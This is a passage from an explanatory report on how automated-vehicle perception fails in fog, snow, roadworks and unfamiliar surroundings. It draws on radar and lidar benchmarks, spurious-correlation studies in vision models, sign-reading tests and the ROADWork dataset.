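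*RADE-Net* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) uses K-Radar to compare a new radar detector with published detectors based on other sensors. The scores below are average precision for cars, from 0 to 100.

| Sensors and detector | Normal | Fog | Rain | Light snow | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar (Voxel-RCNN) | 81.8 | 48.8 | 47.1 | 54.8 | 37.2 |
| Camera and lidar (MixedFusion) | 84.5 | 53.3 | 55.3 | 68.7 | 44.9 |
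| Camera and radar (DPFT) | 55.7 | 63.1 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Radar (RADE-Net) | 60.7 | 85.4 | 55.4 | 68.6 | 67.6 |

Lidar scores well above radar in normal weather and well below it in heavy snow. Comparing the sensors in the same weather is safer than comparing one sensor's scores across different weather, because the scenes differ. Radar scores 85.4 in fog and 60.7 in normal weather, but fog doesn't improve a radar signal. Leitgeb and colleagues attribute the difference to how many cars the annotators labelled in each kind of weather and how far away those cars were. If the cars in the bad-weather scenes were easier to detect, lidar's real loss is larger than the table suggests.

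Radar's lead also depends on a lenient test, which counts a detection as correct if the predicted box overlaps the real car by 30 per cent. When Leitgeb and colleagues required 50 per cent, the detector's score over all weather fell from 64.1 to 39.0. Its score for the car's outline seen from above fell much less, from 68.7 to 61.6, so the radar places a car on the road fairly well but is poor at judging its height. A version of the detector trained on several classes scored 5.4 for pedestrians and 1.5 for bicycles, which reflect radar weakly and were rare in the data. Infineon, which makes radar chips, supported the work.

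### Buried lane lines on Minnesota roads

The Minnesota team also drove its test car, a Chrysler minivan, on local motorways in three kinds of snow. A camera system from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, located the lane lines and rated its own detection from 0 (none) to 3 (excellent). On a clear test track, the rating was 3 most of the time.

In wet snow that melted on the road, the rating stayed at 3 for nearly the whole drive. In moderate snow, which partly covered the lane lines but left them mostly visible to a person, the rating jumped almost constantly between 0, 1 and 2. The car left its lane several times during a short spell of automatic steering, and the safety driver had to take over. In heavy snow the rating was 0 except where a bare patch exposed a line.

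The most revealing drive took place about an hour after a heavy snowfall, on a motorway that ploughs had cleared. Espindola and colleagues judged the road largely safe to drive on, and a person could use the tracks of earlier vehicles to tell where the lanes were. Yet the rating was 0 most of the time. The camera had a clear view of the road, but its software searched only for painted lines, which were still covered in snow. Rajamani, in *Addressing Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles on Winter Roads*, explains that tyres melt the snow in the middle of a lane first, so it lasts longest on the lines.

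The test used one vehicle with one camera system, and the report charts the ratings without stating how much of each drive received each rating. The lane departures are weak evidence by themselves, because the car also strayed on gentle bends in good weather when the camera had located the lines correctly. The ratings are better evidence because they come from the camera system and don't depend on the steering. The team had also planned to record how far away the radar could detect vehicles in falling snow, but the report gives no distances.

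Espindola and colleagues recommend that road agencies take more care to clear the lane lines. They also suggest better satellite positioning, which could locate a car within its lane when its sensors can't detect any markings. This would help the car steer but not detect anything else on the road.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

Carmakers disagree about whether to rely on cameras alone. The best argument for doing so is that people drive with their eyes and engineers have designed roads accordingly. Signs, traffic lights, brake lights and lane lines use colour, shape and lettering, which radar can't record and lidar mostly can't. A car that can't read signs arguably shouldn't be moving, even if its radar still works, so extra sensors would add most in conditions where the car should stop anyway. The cleared motorway in Minnesota supports part of this argument. A person could find the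 lane there by eye, so the car needed better software rather than another sensor.

But the comparison with human eyes is weaker in thick fog. When an object's contrast falls below the noise in the camera image, even better software can recover almost nothing, while radar waves still get through. Drivers also have trouble in fog, and careful ones slow down.

The case for using several kinds of sensor is that they have different weaknesses. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that cameras lose visibility in bad weather and lidar returns become sparse, while radar is more robust but coarse. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* makes a similar argument for combining all three, but gives no detection figures to support it. It also says that the company's cars clean and heat their sensors automatically. Cleaning removes dirt from a lens but doesn't help with fog or lane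 lines buried under snow.

*RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) reports measurements, again from K-Radar, that bear on both positions. Adding lidar to a detector that used cameras and radar raised its score for locating cars in a bird's-eye view from 41.5 to 66.4 across all weather. In heavy snow, the weather that harms lidar most, adding it still helped, but the gain was smaller, from 40.4 to 49.1.

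Park and colleagues also added a camera to two detectors that already used lidar and radar. They sorted K-Radar's 58 recordings by how much of the camera image was usable. The image was entirely clear in 21 recordings and partly obscured by rain, snow or fog in 28, and no objects were visible in the other 9. When they simply trained everything together, the camera raised one detector's score from 77.0 to 81.5 on the clear recordings but lowered it from 59.0 to 55.6 on the fully obscured ones. The other detector's score on the fully obscured recordings fell from 38.8 to 25.4. An extra sensor can therefore make a system worse, as supporters of camera-only designs might expect, but here the extra sensor was the camera. Giving less weight to the unreliable parts of each image avoided almost all of the loss and kept most or all of the gain.

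These results favour using several sensors to detect cars in fog and snow, if the software combines them carefully. They don't show how far a camera-only system would fall behind, because neither K-Radar comparison includes one. They also cover only cars up to 72 metres ahead and within 6.4 metres to either side. The extra sensors don't fully compensate for an obscured camera. The lidar-and-radar detector scored 77.0 when the camera images were clear but only 59.0 when the camera was fully obscured, no doubt partly because the same weather also degraded the lidar.

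Detection scores alone cannot show whether a camera-only car is safer on the road than one with three kinds of sensor, because safety also depends on what the car does when its perception gets worse. A camera-only car that stops in thick fog may well be safer than a three-sensor car that keeps going. A proper comparison would require running both designs on the same roads in the same weather and recording what each missed and how each responded.

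## Why trained recognisers fail in rare surroundings even when the image is clear

Mahin and colleagues' detectors were trained without dark images, which probably contributed to their poorer performance at night. Unfamiliar surroundings can also cause failures on their own, even in good light and with a clean lens. For example, a car may miss a legible stop sign because a road crew has put it halfway along a block, where stop signs almost never appear.

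### What training minimises

Engineers train a network by adjusting it to lower its average loss over a set of labelled examples. The loss for each example is a number that is small when the network's output is close to the label and large when it is confidently wrong. In their survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that this method assumes the network will receive the same mix of data in use as in training, which is rarely true.

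The average loss, like the aggregate failure rate, weights each group of examples by its share of the total. Suppose one training image in a thousand shows a stop sign halfway along a block. A change to the network that adds 1 to the loss on each of those images and subtracts 0.002 from the loss on every other image lowers the average, so training favours it.

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, construct a case small enough to work through by hand. Their numbers have no road setting, but we can read them as a detector that has to tell stop signs from red advertisements. Let y be +1 for a stop sign and −1 for an advertisement, and let s be +1 at a junction and −1 along a block. The detector receives two measurements, plus a little noise:

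x₁ = 4s

x₂ = s + 3y

The first measurement depends only on the surroundings, and the second depends mostly on the object. Stop signs are usually at junctions and advertisements are usually along the block, but a small share α of the examples are exceptions. The detector multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero.

| Group | Share of examples | x₁ | x₂ | Total with weights 1 and 1 | Total with weights −1 and 4 |
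|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign at a junction | (1 − α)/2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Advertisement along a block | (1 − α)/2 | −4 | −4 | −8 | −12 |
| Stop sign along a block | α/2 | −4 | 2 | −2 | 12 |
| Advertisement at a junction | α/2 | 4 | −2 | 2 | −12 |

With weights of 1 and 1, the total is 5s + 3y, where s represents the surroundings and y the object. The surroundings outweigh the object, so the detector misclassifies both rare groups. With weights of −1 and 4, the surroundings cancel out, leaving 12y, and the detector classifies every group correctly. The measurements therefore contained all the information the detector needed.

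Ordinary training still ends up close to equal weights if the rare groups are rare enough. Training usually limits how large the weights can grow, so a fair comparison scales both pairs to the same length, say 1. The common examples then score 5.7 with equal weights but only 2.9 with the pair that classifies every example correctly. Sohoni and colleagues use the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score in the right direction, so a higher m means a lower loss. If α is one in a thousand, the average loss is about 0.005 for equal weights and 0.053 for the other pair. The weights with the lowest loss are not exactly equal, but they also misclassify both rare groups.

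As α shrinks towards zero, the accuracy of ordinary training on its worst group shrinks at least in proportion. If engineers instead minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst, accuracy on that group falls short of 100 per cent only by an amount proportional to α. The contrast is real but depends partly on the setup, because Sohoni and colleagues let the noise shrink along with α, which makes the groups easier to separate as they get rarer. The rare groups also have to be very rare, since ordinary training would get all four groups right if α were 1 per cent and the weights were still limited to a length of 1.

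Neural networks are far more flexible than a detector with two weights and can often fit even the rare examples in their training set, but they may still do badly on new rare examples. Sohoni and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. It classified 95.1 per cent of the test images correctly overall, but only 46.3 per cent of those in the group where it did worst.

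### Hard groups and rare groups

Sohoni and colleagues distinguish groups that are rare from groups that are inherently hard because they look too much like another class. They measure inherent hardness by the lowest worst-group error that any model could achieve. Packed snow over the number makes a speed limit sign inherently hard for a camera, because the image no longer shows which limit the sign gives. A clean stop sign halfway along a block is only rare. Collecting more examples, or giving them more weight, should help with the clean sign but can do little for the snow-covered one.

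Errors in a context can come from the images themselves or from how the recogniser was trained, and in many contexts they come from both. A high failure rate doesn't separate the two causes, but one way to do so is to train with known groups and measure how much the error falls. Across the four image tasks that Sohoni and colleagues used, this cut the worst-group error by 51 per cent on average, so on average at least half of that error was not inherent to the images.

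### Animals in unfamiliar places

In the sign example, the detector relied on the surroundings because they usually matched the right answer. Camera traps, which are unattended cameras triggered by heat or movement, are a convenient way to test for this in real images. Because a camera trap doesn't move, it photographs many animals against the same background, and a network can learn to connect a species with a particular clearing.

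Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained a network on images from ten of the locations. They then tested it on images the same cameras had taken on other days, and on images from nine new locations in the same region with a similar mix of species. The table shows how often the network named the wrong animal.

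| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping out most of the background cut the gap in error between familiar and new locations from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the wider background accounted for about half of the gap. But the error on cropped images still more than doubled at new locations. The remaining gap may come from the strip of background left in each crop, or from differences in camera, lighting and viewing angle.

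More images from the same training locations barely improved accuracy at new ones. The network correctly named 80.6 per cent of the cropped animals at new locations when trained on a quarter of the images from each training location, and 83.4 per cent when trained on all of them. The ability to find animals also transferred much better than the ability to name them. The mean average precision (mAP) of a separate detector, which only had to locate the animals, fell from about 0.77 at familiar locations to about 0.71 at new ones.

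Later tests also found lower accuracy in new places, but the drop varied widely. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites a study of images from Canada's national parks in which accuracy fell from 95.6 per cent at the training locations to 68.7 per cent at unseen ones. That study's network found 97 per cent of the animals in classes with more than 1,000 training images, but on average only 75 per cent in classes with fewer than 500. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes a better result from Gabon, where a model was 90 per cent accurate at 227 camera stations that its developers had kept out of training. Regions also differ in their species, and Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attribute the worst failures to new backgrounds combined with species the model has never seen.

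Surroundings can also change while the camera stays in place. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2, a model that can name more than 800,000 species, on 546 camera traps that had each run for at least six months. They gave it a list of the species to expect at each site. Its accuracy was above 90 per cent at 161 of the cameras but between 50 and 80 per cent at another 162.

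Retraining the model on a site's own past pictures often made it worse. Across twenty cameras that Jeon and colleagues report individually, simple retraining lowered average accuracy on the next period's pictures from 75.8 to 53.2 per cent. Some species had appeared in only a few pictures, and the backgrounds and mix of animals changed from one period to the next. A method that adjusted fewer of the model's parameters and allowed for rare species raised the average to 82.2 per cent.

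Camera-trap results probably overstate the problem for cars. A carmaker's training images come from thousands of streets, so no kind of object is as closely associated with one background as deer are with a clearing in camera-trap images. But a rare scene, such as a lane closure at night, may appear at only a few places in the training set, and the network then has about as little variety to learn from as one trained on images from ten cameras.

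### The collapsed lung and the chest drain

The animal studies could compare locations because every picture came with a record of where it was taken. In other datasets, the labels often omit the differences that affect performance. Hidden stratification is poor performance on a subset of cases that the labels do not distinguish, so it does not show in the overall score. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, used three methods to look for it in X-rays and found differences in performance of up to 20 per cent on clinically important subsets.

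The most direct way to find these failures is for an expert to decide in advance which subsets matter and label the test images accordingly, a method called schema completion. A radiologist did this for a network that found 98.1 per cent of hip fractures overall. The network found only 91.1 per cent of the fractures in one part of the hip and 90.0 per cent of those that were subtle on the image. The test set had only 38 subtle fractures, so the 90.0 per cent figure reflects about four misses. The method also can't find a subset that the expert didn't think of.

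Schema completion also showed that a network's worst group need not be rare. A second network sorted X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands into normal and abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues scored it by AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one. The AUC was 0.91 overall. It was 0.98 for images with metal implants, which made up only 11 per cent of the abnormal cases, and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease, which made up 43 per cent. The signs of this disease are subtle, and the original labellers had marked only 60 per cent of these images as abnormal, so the network was trained on many diseased joints labelled as normal.

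A radiologist looked for patterns in the mistakes of a network that reads chest X-rays, a method called error auditing. Many of the collapsed lungs the network had missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. In the test set, 80 per cent of collapsed lungs had one. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, against 0.87 overall. The network had evidently learned to use the treatment as a sign of the disease. It was therefore weakest on untreated patients, for whom a warning would be most useful, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while patients with a drain already have a diagnosis and are usually out of danger.

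These AUC figures are not quite consistent. If all three were calculated with the same healthy images, the overall figure would be the weighted average of the other two, 0.91. The direction of the gap is plausible given what the radiologist saw, but its exact size is less certain.

In the remaining approach, algorithmic measurement, software groups images that the network represents similarly and compares the groups' error rates. For collapsed lungs, it produced a high-error group in which 17 per cent of the cases had drains and a low-error group in which 84 per cent did. On the X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, it failed to separate the subsets that the radiologist had identified.

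### Subgroups missing from the records

Hospitals often check for uneven performance by comparing results across attributes in their records, such as age and sex. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tested how much this misses. They trained a network to recognise enlarged hearts in X-rays and split its results by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex, other diseases and visible artefacts. They also had software sort the X-rays into 15 groups without using those attributes. Accuracy was about 90 per cent in most of these groups but below 60 per cent in some. No group defined by a recorded attribute had accuracy that low, and the weak groups did not match any age, sex or ethnicity.

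Their most extreme result, a group of 738 photographs of skin lesions on which a network was only 5 per cent accurate, needs some caution. Just 17 of the lesions were malignant, so the network must have wrongly called at least 680 benign ones malignant. The software sorts images partly by the network's own predictions, so it may simply have gathered false alarms into one group. A low-accuracy group found this way is a reason to look for a context, but somebody still has to work out what its images have in common.

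Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, estimate the missing records from the images, after checking the estimates on a small set of patients whose records are complete. This gives each group a name that a doctor can use. In photographs of the retina, the largest gap in accuracy was between age groups, at 18.2 percentage points. For skin lesions, it was between parts of the body, at 50.3 points. Li and colleagues warn that their estimates do not recover the true records, and that no single list of risky groups applies to every kind of image. They tested the method on only one external dataset, so it isn't clear how well it would work in other hospitals.

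### Why confidence stays high

It would help if a network's confidence at least fell in rare surroundings, but it may not. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of its predictions at 90 per cent confidence are correct. A model that is well calibrated on one mix of cases can be badly overconfident on another.

Suppose the sign detector turns its total into a probability with the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^(−total)). With both weights set to 1, the stop sign along the block has a total of −2, so the detector is 88 per cent confident that the sign is an advertisement. If one example in a thousand belongs to a rare group, the detector's average confidence is 99.95 per cent and its accuracy is 99.9 per cent, so a check on ordinary data would find almost nothing wrong. If the car then moves to a district full of roadworks, where one example in five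 belongs to a rare group, accuracy falls to 80 per cent but average confidence is still almost 98 per cent.

The detector computes its confidence from the same measurements and weights as its answer, so a misleading cue raises its confidence in the wrong answer. The confidence formula compares only the classes the detector was trained on and does not measure how unusual the scene is.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona show two confident errors from their new locations. The network labelled a bobcat as a domestic cat in three successive pictures, with an average confidence of 0.82, and labelled another bobcat, in an unfamiliar pose, as a raccoon with a confidence of 0.84. They chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples do not show how often confident errors occur or how far calibration drifts in a new place. Other errors had low confidence. In the missed animals they illustrate for their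 detector, the highest confidence was below 0.2, which is little help to a car because it falls below any usual threshold.

If a model's confidence reliably tracked its accuracy across sites, ecologists could use it to decide, before labelling any pictures, whether to trust the model at a new camera. Jeon and colleagues still list how to make that decision as an open problem.

### Whether larger models narrow the gap

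Developers now train vision-language models, which connect images with text, on billions of pictures from the web. Large collections contain the same regularities as small ones, so these models may still rely on the background, even if they have seen more cows on beaches and stop signs at roadworks. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of MSCOCO, a widely used photo dataset in which objects tend to appear in characteristic settings.

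*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares 194 publicly available models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. It measures general accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes of object. To test the effect of misleading surroundings, it uses UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which the model has to tell city cars from country vehicles such as pickups. The vehicle, the background and an added object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can each be urban or rural, which makes eight groups of images. The hardest are those in which the background and the added object both suggest the wrong answer.

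Larger models tended to do better on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy (1 would be perfect agreement). Size had almost no correlation with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.05). ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy. Three models that scored between 83 and 85 per cent on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4, 73.6 and 31.2 per cent on UrbanCars, the last of which is worse than guessing between the two kinds of car.

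Larger models often differ from smaller ones in other ways, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on the worst UrbanCars group. The loss was not consistent, since the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. More training data helped more consistently, with a correlation of 0.41, and so did careful data selection. Models trained on about two billion filtered images averaged 78.7 per cent on the worst group, while those trained on a similar number of unfiltered images averaged 54.1 per cent. Design differences between those models may explain some of the gap, but larger and better-selected datasets also gave better results in comparisons that held the model family and image resolution fixed.

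Chatbots that answer questions about pictures had the same weakness in 2025. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 real images with misleading cues and tested 15 models on them. An open umbrella on a sunny day, for example, can lead a model to answer that it is raining. All 15 scored below the 40.7 per cent expected from random guessing, and the best reached 37.9 per cent. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64 and 85 per cent.

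Yang and colleagues chose the 124 images from GPT-4o's mistakes, so that model's score of 15 per cent is meaningless, and similar models probably scored lower as a result. On new images that they generated with the same cues, the best model scored 51 per cent, still far below its 82 per cent on ordinary questions. Size made no clear difference here either. The larger of two Llama models scored 78 per cent on ordinary questions, compared with 73 for the smaller. On the misleading ones it scored 31 per cent, compared with 38 for the smaller, a difference of only eight images. Developers have since replaced all these models, and the newer ones may do better.

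Newer models can bring gains that size alone does not. Fergus trained two generations of an open wildlife model on the same British images with the same method. On pictures from a separate citizen-science project, the newer model was 90.6 per cent accurate, compared with 88.8 per cent for the older one, and it misclassified roe deer as fallow deer 69 per cent less often. The two versions did not differ significantly on a smaller set of pictures from contributors with no images in the training archive.

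When Yang and colleagues trained a small model on generated examples of misleading cues, its accuracy on cues it had never seen rose from 35 to 78 per cent. But its overall performance dropped by 14 per cent, which suggests that some of its ordinary accuracy had come from relying on such cues.

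## Reading signs and temporary road layouts

To obey a sign, a car's software has to find it in the image, classify it or read its text, decide whether it applies to this lane at this time, and reconcile it with the stored map. If each of these four steps succeeded 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the car would handle about 92 per cent of signs correctly. But the steps tend to fail together. For example, a temporary sign in snow is hard to find, hard to read and missing from the map.

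### Finding the sign in time

A car has to find a stop sign while it still has room to stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, built a test around this requirement at NIST, the US standards institute. They calculate the stopping distance in metres as

stopping distance = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road surface. The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the braking distance. At 30 mph (48.3 km/h) with a one-second reaction, a car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25).

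Vassilev and colleagues tested five general-purpose detectors in a driving simulator, with a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. They averaged the detectors' confidence scores, counting any score below 0.2 as zero. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign. The first 972 scenarios combined different amounts of cloud, rain and fog and different sun directions and heights with four vehicle arrangements: no vehicle, an ambulance hiding a little of the sign, an ambulance hiding more of it, and a fire engine parked behind it. Another 1,056 scenarios added more extreme weather and obstructions such as trees and bushes. The table shows some of the cases the study describes in detail.

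| Scenario | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Where confidence reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, nothing in the way | above 0.75 | before 25.55 m |
| Clear day, ambulance hiding part of the sign | about 0 | 13.55 m |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | about 0 | about 12.5 m |
| Night with cloud, rain and fog, same ambulance | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Heavy rain and fog, low sun, tree hiding part of the sign | 0.70 | 19.55 m, then lost until about 8 m |

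A car travelling at 30 mph that detects the sign at 13.55 metres cannot stop before reaching it. With a one-second reaction time, the car travels 13.4 metres before its brakes come on, so it would stop about 12 metres past the sign. In these cases the ambulance caused most of the reduction in detection distance. Adding rain, fog and darkness shortened the distance by only another one to three metres.

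Thicker fog lowered confidence in every arrangement of vehicles, and results were least consistent in thick fog with the sun at its lowest. The lowest sun in the first set was 10 degrees below the horizon, so what the study treats as an effect of sun angle is an effect of darkness and provides little evidence about glare.

The test is lenient in some ways and strict in others. With f = 0.75, the formula assumes that the car brakes at three quarters of the acceleration of gravity, which Vassilev and colleagues call comfortable but is an emergency stop. They also used the dry-road stopping distance for rain, when the car would need about twice as much. But a real car could start slowing at a confidence below 0.75 and would also have tracking, a map and perhaps lidar. The five detectors were trained on everyday photographs rather than driving scenes, and the simulator's weather is simplified.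 Vassilev and colleagues report that many scenarios went well but don't count them, so the study shows how recognition can come too late without measuring how often it does.

Two runs with a real car past a stop sign partly blocked by a person gave similar results. At 25 mph, the car needed about 19 metres to stop, but the detectors' confidence stayed near zero until it was closer than that and passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. At 10 mph, the detectors found the sign at 28 metres, but their average confidence dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres before recovering at 7 metres. A car already braking for the sign might have released its brakes when confidence dropped.

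### Reading what the sign says

Software can identify a stop sign from its shape and colour, but it has to read the number on a speed limit sign, and many roadworks signs contain only text. For *ROADWork*, Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues (2024) collected pictures of American roadworks that show 360 different sign texts and 62 kinds of graphic. In the 2025 conference version, they tested how well existing software reads the text.

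Glass, a program built for finding and reading text in photographs, got 56 per cent of the words right. Two general-purpose chatbot models of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 12 per cent and 4.5 per cent. Gemini's errors were mostly in locating the text. Its output included 94 per cent of the characters on the signs, but only 15 per cent of the characters it returned were correct.

Distance was the main problem for Glass. It read only 13 per cent of the words on signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. A sign 75 centimetres wide appears that small from about 40 metres away if the camera has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view. A car at 100 km/h covers that distance in 1.4 seconds. Motorway signs are larger partly for this reason. Ghosh and colleagues used a detector trained on their own pictures to cut out each sign, then enlarged the cut-out before Glass read it. This raised accuracy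 to 32 per cent on small signs and 60 per cent on all signs. They did not retrain Glass because their labels don't mark individual letters.

Dirt caused errors even close up, as when Glass read "Keep Right" as "Keep Bight". Software can correct a mistake like that by comparing the text with a list of known phrases, but the list doesn't help if snow or dirt makes a 30 look like an 80, since both are real speed limits. Temporary limits on electronic boards are also difficult to read, because the lamps often flicker too fast for people to notice and a short camera exposure can catch them while they are dark.

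### Deciding whether the sign applies

A car can read a sign correctly and still be wrong to obey it, because the sign may not apply to that car. For example, the lower speed limit on an exit ramp is often visible from the main carriageway, where drivers have to ignore it. Some signs in ROADWork are only for pedestrians or delivery vehicles, and one is a notice that a Burger King is closed during construction, which matters only to people going there. Snow can also cause this kind of mistake by covering the small plate under a sign that limits it to certain hours or to lorries, even if the sign itself is clear.

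The instruction can also change while the sign is in view. *Supplemental Material for ROADWork*, by Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues, shows a worker turning a sign from STOP to SLOW as a truck passes. Tracking software that keeps its first reading to protect against flicker would leave the car waiting. If the worker instead turned the sign from SLOW to STOP, the same software could send the car into oncoming traffic.

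The lower speed limits in school zones also depend on timing, because they usually apply only at certain hours or while lamps are flashing. NHTSA is considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed these limits. According to La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026), the agency received the petition on 23 September 2026 and opened a file, DP26010, on 9 October. The petition covers about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles from the 2026 model year, driving with the automated system engaged.

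The evidence so far is thin. The file lists four incidents and no crashes or injuries. AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* says one was reported to NHTSA's defects office and three came from social media. Despite that headline, NHTSA has not opened a formal defect investigation and has until 21 January 2027 to decide whether to do so. Even if the videos show speeding, they may not reveal the cause. The software could have missed the sign, misread it or wrongly treated the limit as not in force, or the planner could have failed to follow a correctly read limit.

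### When the map disagrees

A stored map usually helps the car, but it can lead the car to reject a correct detection. Suppose that one stretch of street in 10,000 has a temporary stop sign. The camera software reports a stop sign on 90 per cent of those stretches, and also on one in 1,000 of the others, where it has mistaken an advertisement or a reflection for a sign. If the software reports a stop sign that isn't on the map, the chance that it is real is

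(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.08

Trusting the map would therefore be right about 11 times out of 12. A cautious car could slow down anyway, but it would brake for about eleven false signs for every real one. In roadworks, where perhaps one stretch in ten has a temporary stop sign, the same report of a sign is 99 per cent likely to be correct. So the car has to recognise that it is in roadworks before it can judge how much to trust the report. If snow has hidden the cones, the car may detect a real sign but dismiss it as false.

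Temporary speed limits create a similar conflict. If a car follows the map's limit of 70 instead of a roadworks sign showing 40, it will speed past the crew. But a car that always follows the sign may stay at 40 for miles longer than necessary if it misses the sign that ends the restriction, or if the crew forgot to remove the 40 sign.

Old lane markings are harder still to handle, because they match the map. Road crews often leave the original lines in place or remove them imperfectly, and then mark a new lane with cones or temporary paint. In Germany the temporary lines are yellow and override the white ones, so a car there needs to distinguish the two colours at night and in the rain. The old paint and the map may both indicate a lane that the crew has closed, while only the cones show the closure. Software that follows the majority of its sources would choose the closed lane. But the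 map and the old paint match only because both show the road as it was before the work began, so together they are hardly better evidence than either alone.

### Why roadworks are hard to learn

Crews arrange cones, barriers and signs to suit each site, so layouts vary. Ghosh and colleagues found that the equipment also looks different between American cities. A line of cones closes a lane only because drivers see the cones as a line, whereas a detector detects separate small objects, often with gaps wide enough for a car.

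Roadworks are also rare in training data. Of the 1,000 driving sequences in nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, only 19 include a work zone. Ghosh and colleagues searched two larger image collections and found 969 work-zone images in total, which made up 0.4 per cent of BDD100K and 2.3 per cent of Mapillary. The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because the search only accepted images in which roadworks equipment filled at least a tenth of the picture. Robotaxi companies have far more data but don't publish it.

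To build the ROADWork dataset, Ghosh and colleagues photographed 2,338 scenes while driving around Pittsburgh. They then ran software over nearly 45 million frames of road-inspection video, which produced about 100,000 candidates, and picked out 5,078 by hand. They kept only about one frame in 9,000, partly because they wanted varied scenes. With later additions, the dataset has 9,650 labelled images and 4,375 half-minute videos. It covers some 5,000 work zones, mostly in 18 US cities, and also records the path the car took in 129,017 images.

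The table compares general-purpose models, which look for whatever objects a user names, with models trained on ROADWork. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 100, for finding and outlining objects. In the last column, each common kind of sign graphic counts as a separate class.

| Model | Roadworks objects | With separate sign graphics |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSeeD, general-purpose | 2.9 | 1.0 |
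| Detic, general-purpose | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| Mask R-CNN, trained on ROADWork | 29.9 | 17.6 |
| Mask DINO, trained on ROADWork | 36.4 | 30.0 |
| Mask DINO, with extra labelled video frames | 39.0 | 32.8 |

Unfamiliar vocabulary may explain some of the gap, since a general-purpose model's training data may not have included the term "tubular marker". But the dataset also includes everyday objects such as fences, and these models missed most of the objects in it. Mask R-CNN, an older and fairly simple design, scored more than 25 points higher after training on suitable examples. For roadworks, relevant training data evidently mattered more than the enormous general datasets used to train the other models.

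The training also carried over to other places. On BDD100K and Mapillary, the trained Mask R-CNN found 969 work-zone images and Detic found 157, and a larger share of the trained model's detections were correct. It also found roadworks in Europe and Asia. Performance still differed between cities, by 7.4 points in one comparison, and a score of 39 leaves a lot of room for improvement.

After detecting roadworks objects, a car must also find a way through them. Ghosh and colleagues trained software to predict where the driver would go next. When it could identify roadworks objects, it predicted the direction of the destination to within half a degree in 53.6 per cent of cases, compared with 43.7 per cent when it could identify only ordinary street objects. It did worst on sharply curved paths, where the crew had moved the route furthest from the usual lane, with 38.4 per cent of predictions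 within half a degree. The supplement also cites customers' videos of a commercial self-driving car. In one, the car misses a left-detour sign, and in another, it doesn't change its planned path for an arrow board.

### Vision-language models as planners

Some carmakers have begun to use vision-language models to help plan the car's path, hoping the models' general knowledge will be useful in unusual scenes. In *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*, Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six such models on ROADWork. Each model received images from a drive and had to predict the car's path. An attempt failed if the predicted path was on average more than 50 pixels from the driver's actual path and its endpoint was more than 100 pixels off. A scene counted as a failure if more than half of its attempts failed.

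By this measure, the models failed in 70 to 82 per cent of the scenes. The paper's abstract gives 68 per cent, which is lower than the result for any of the six models.

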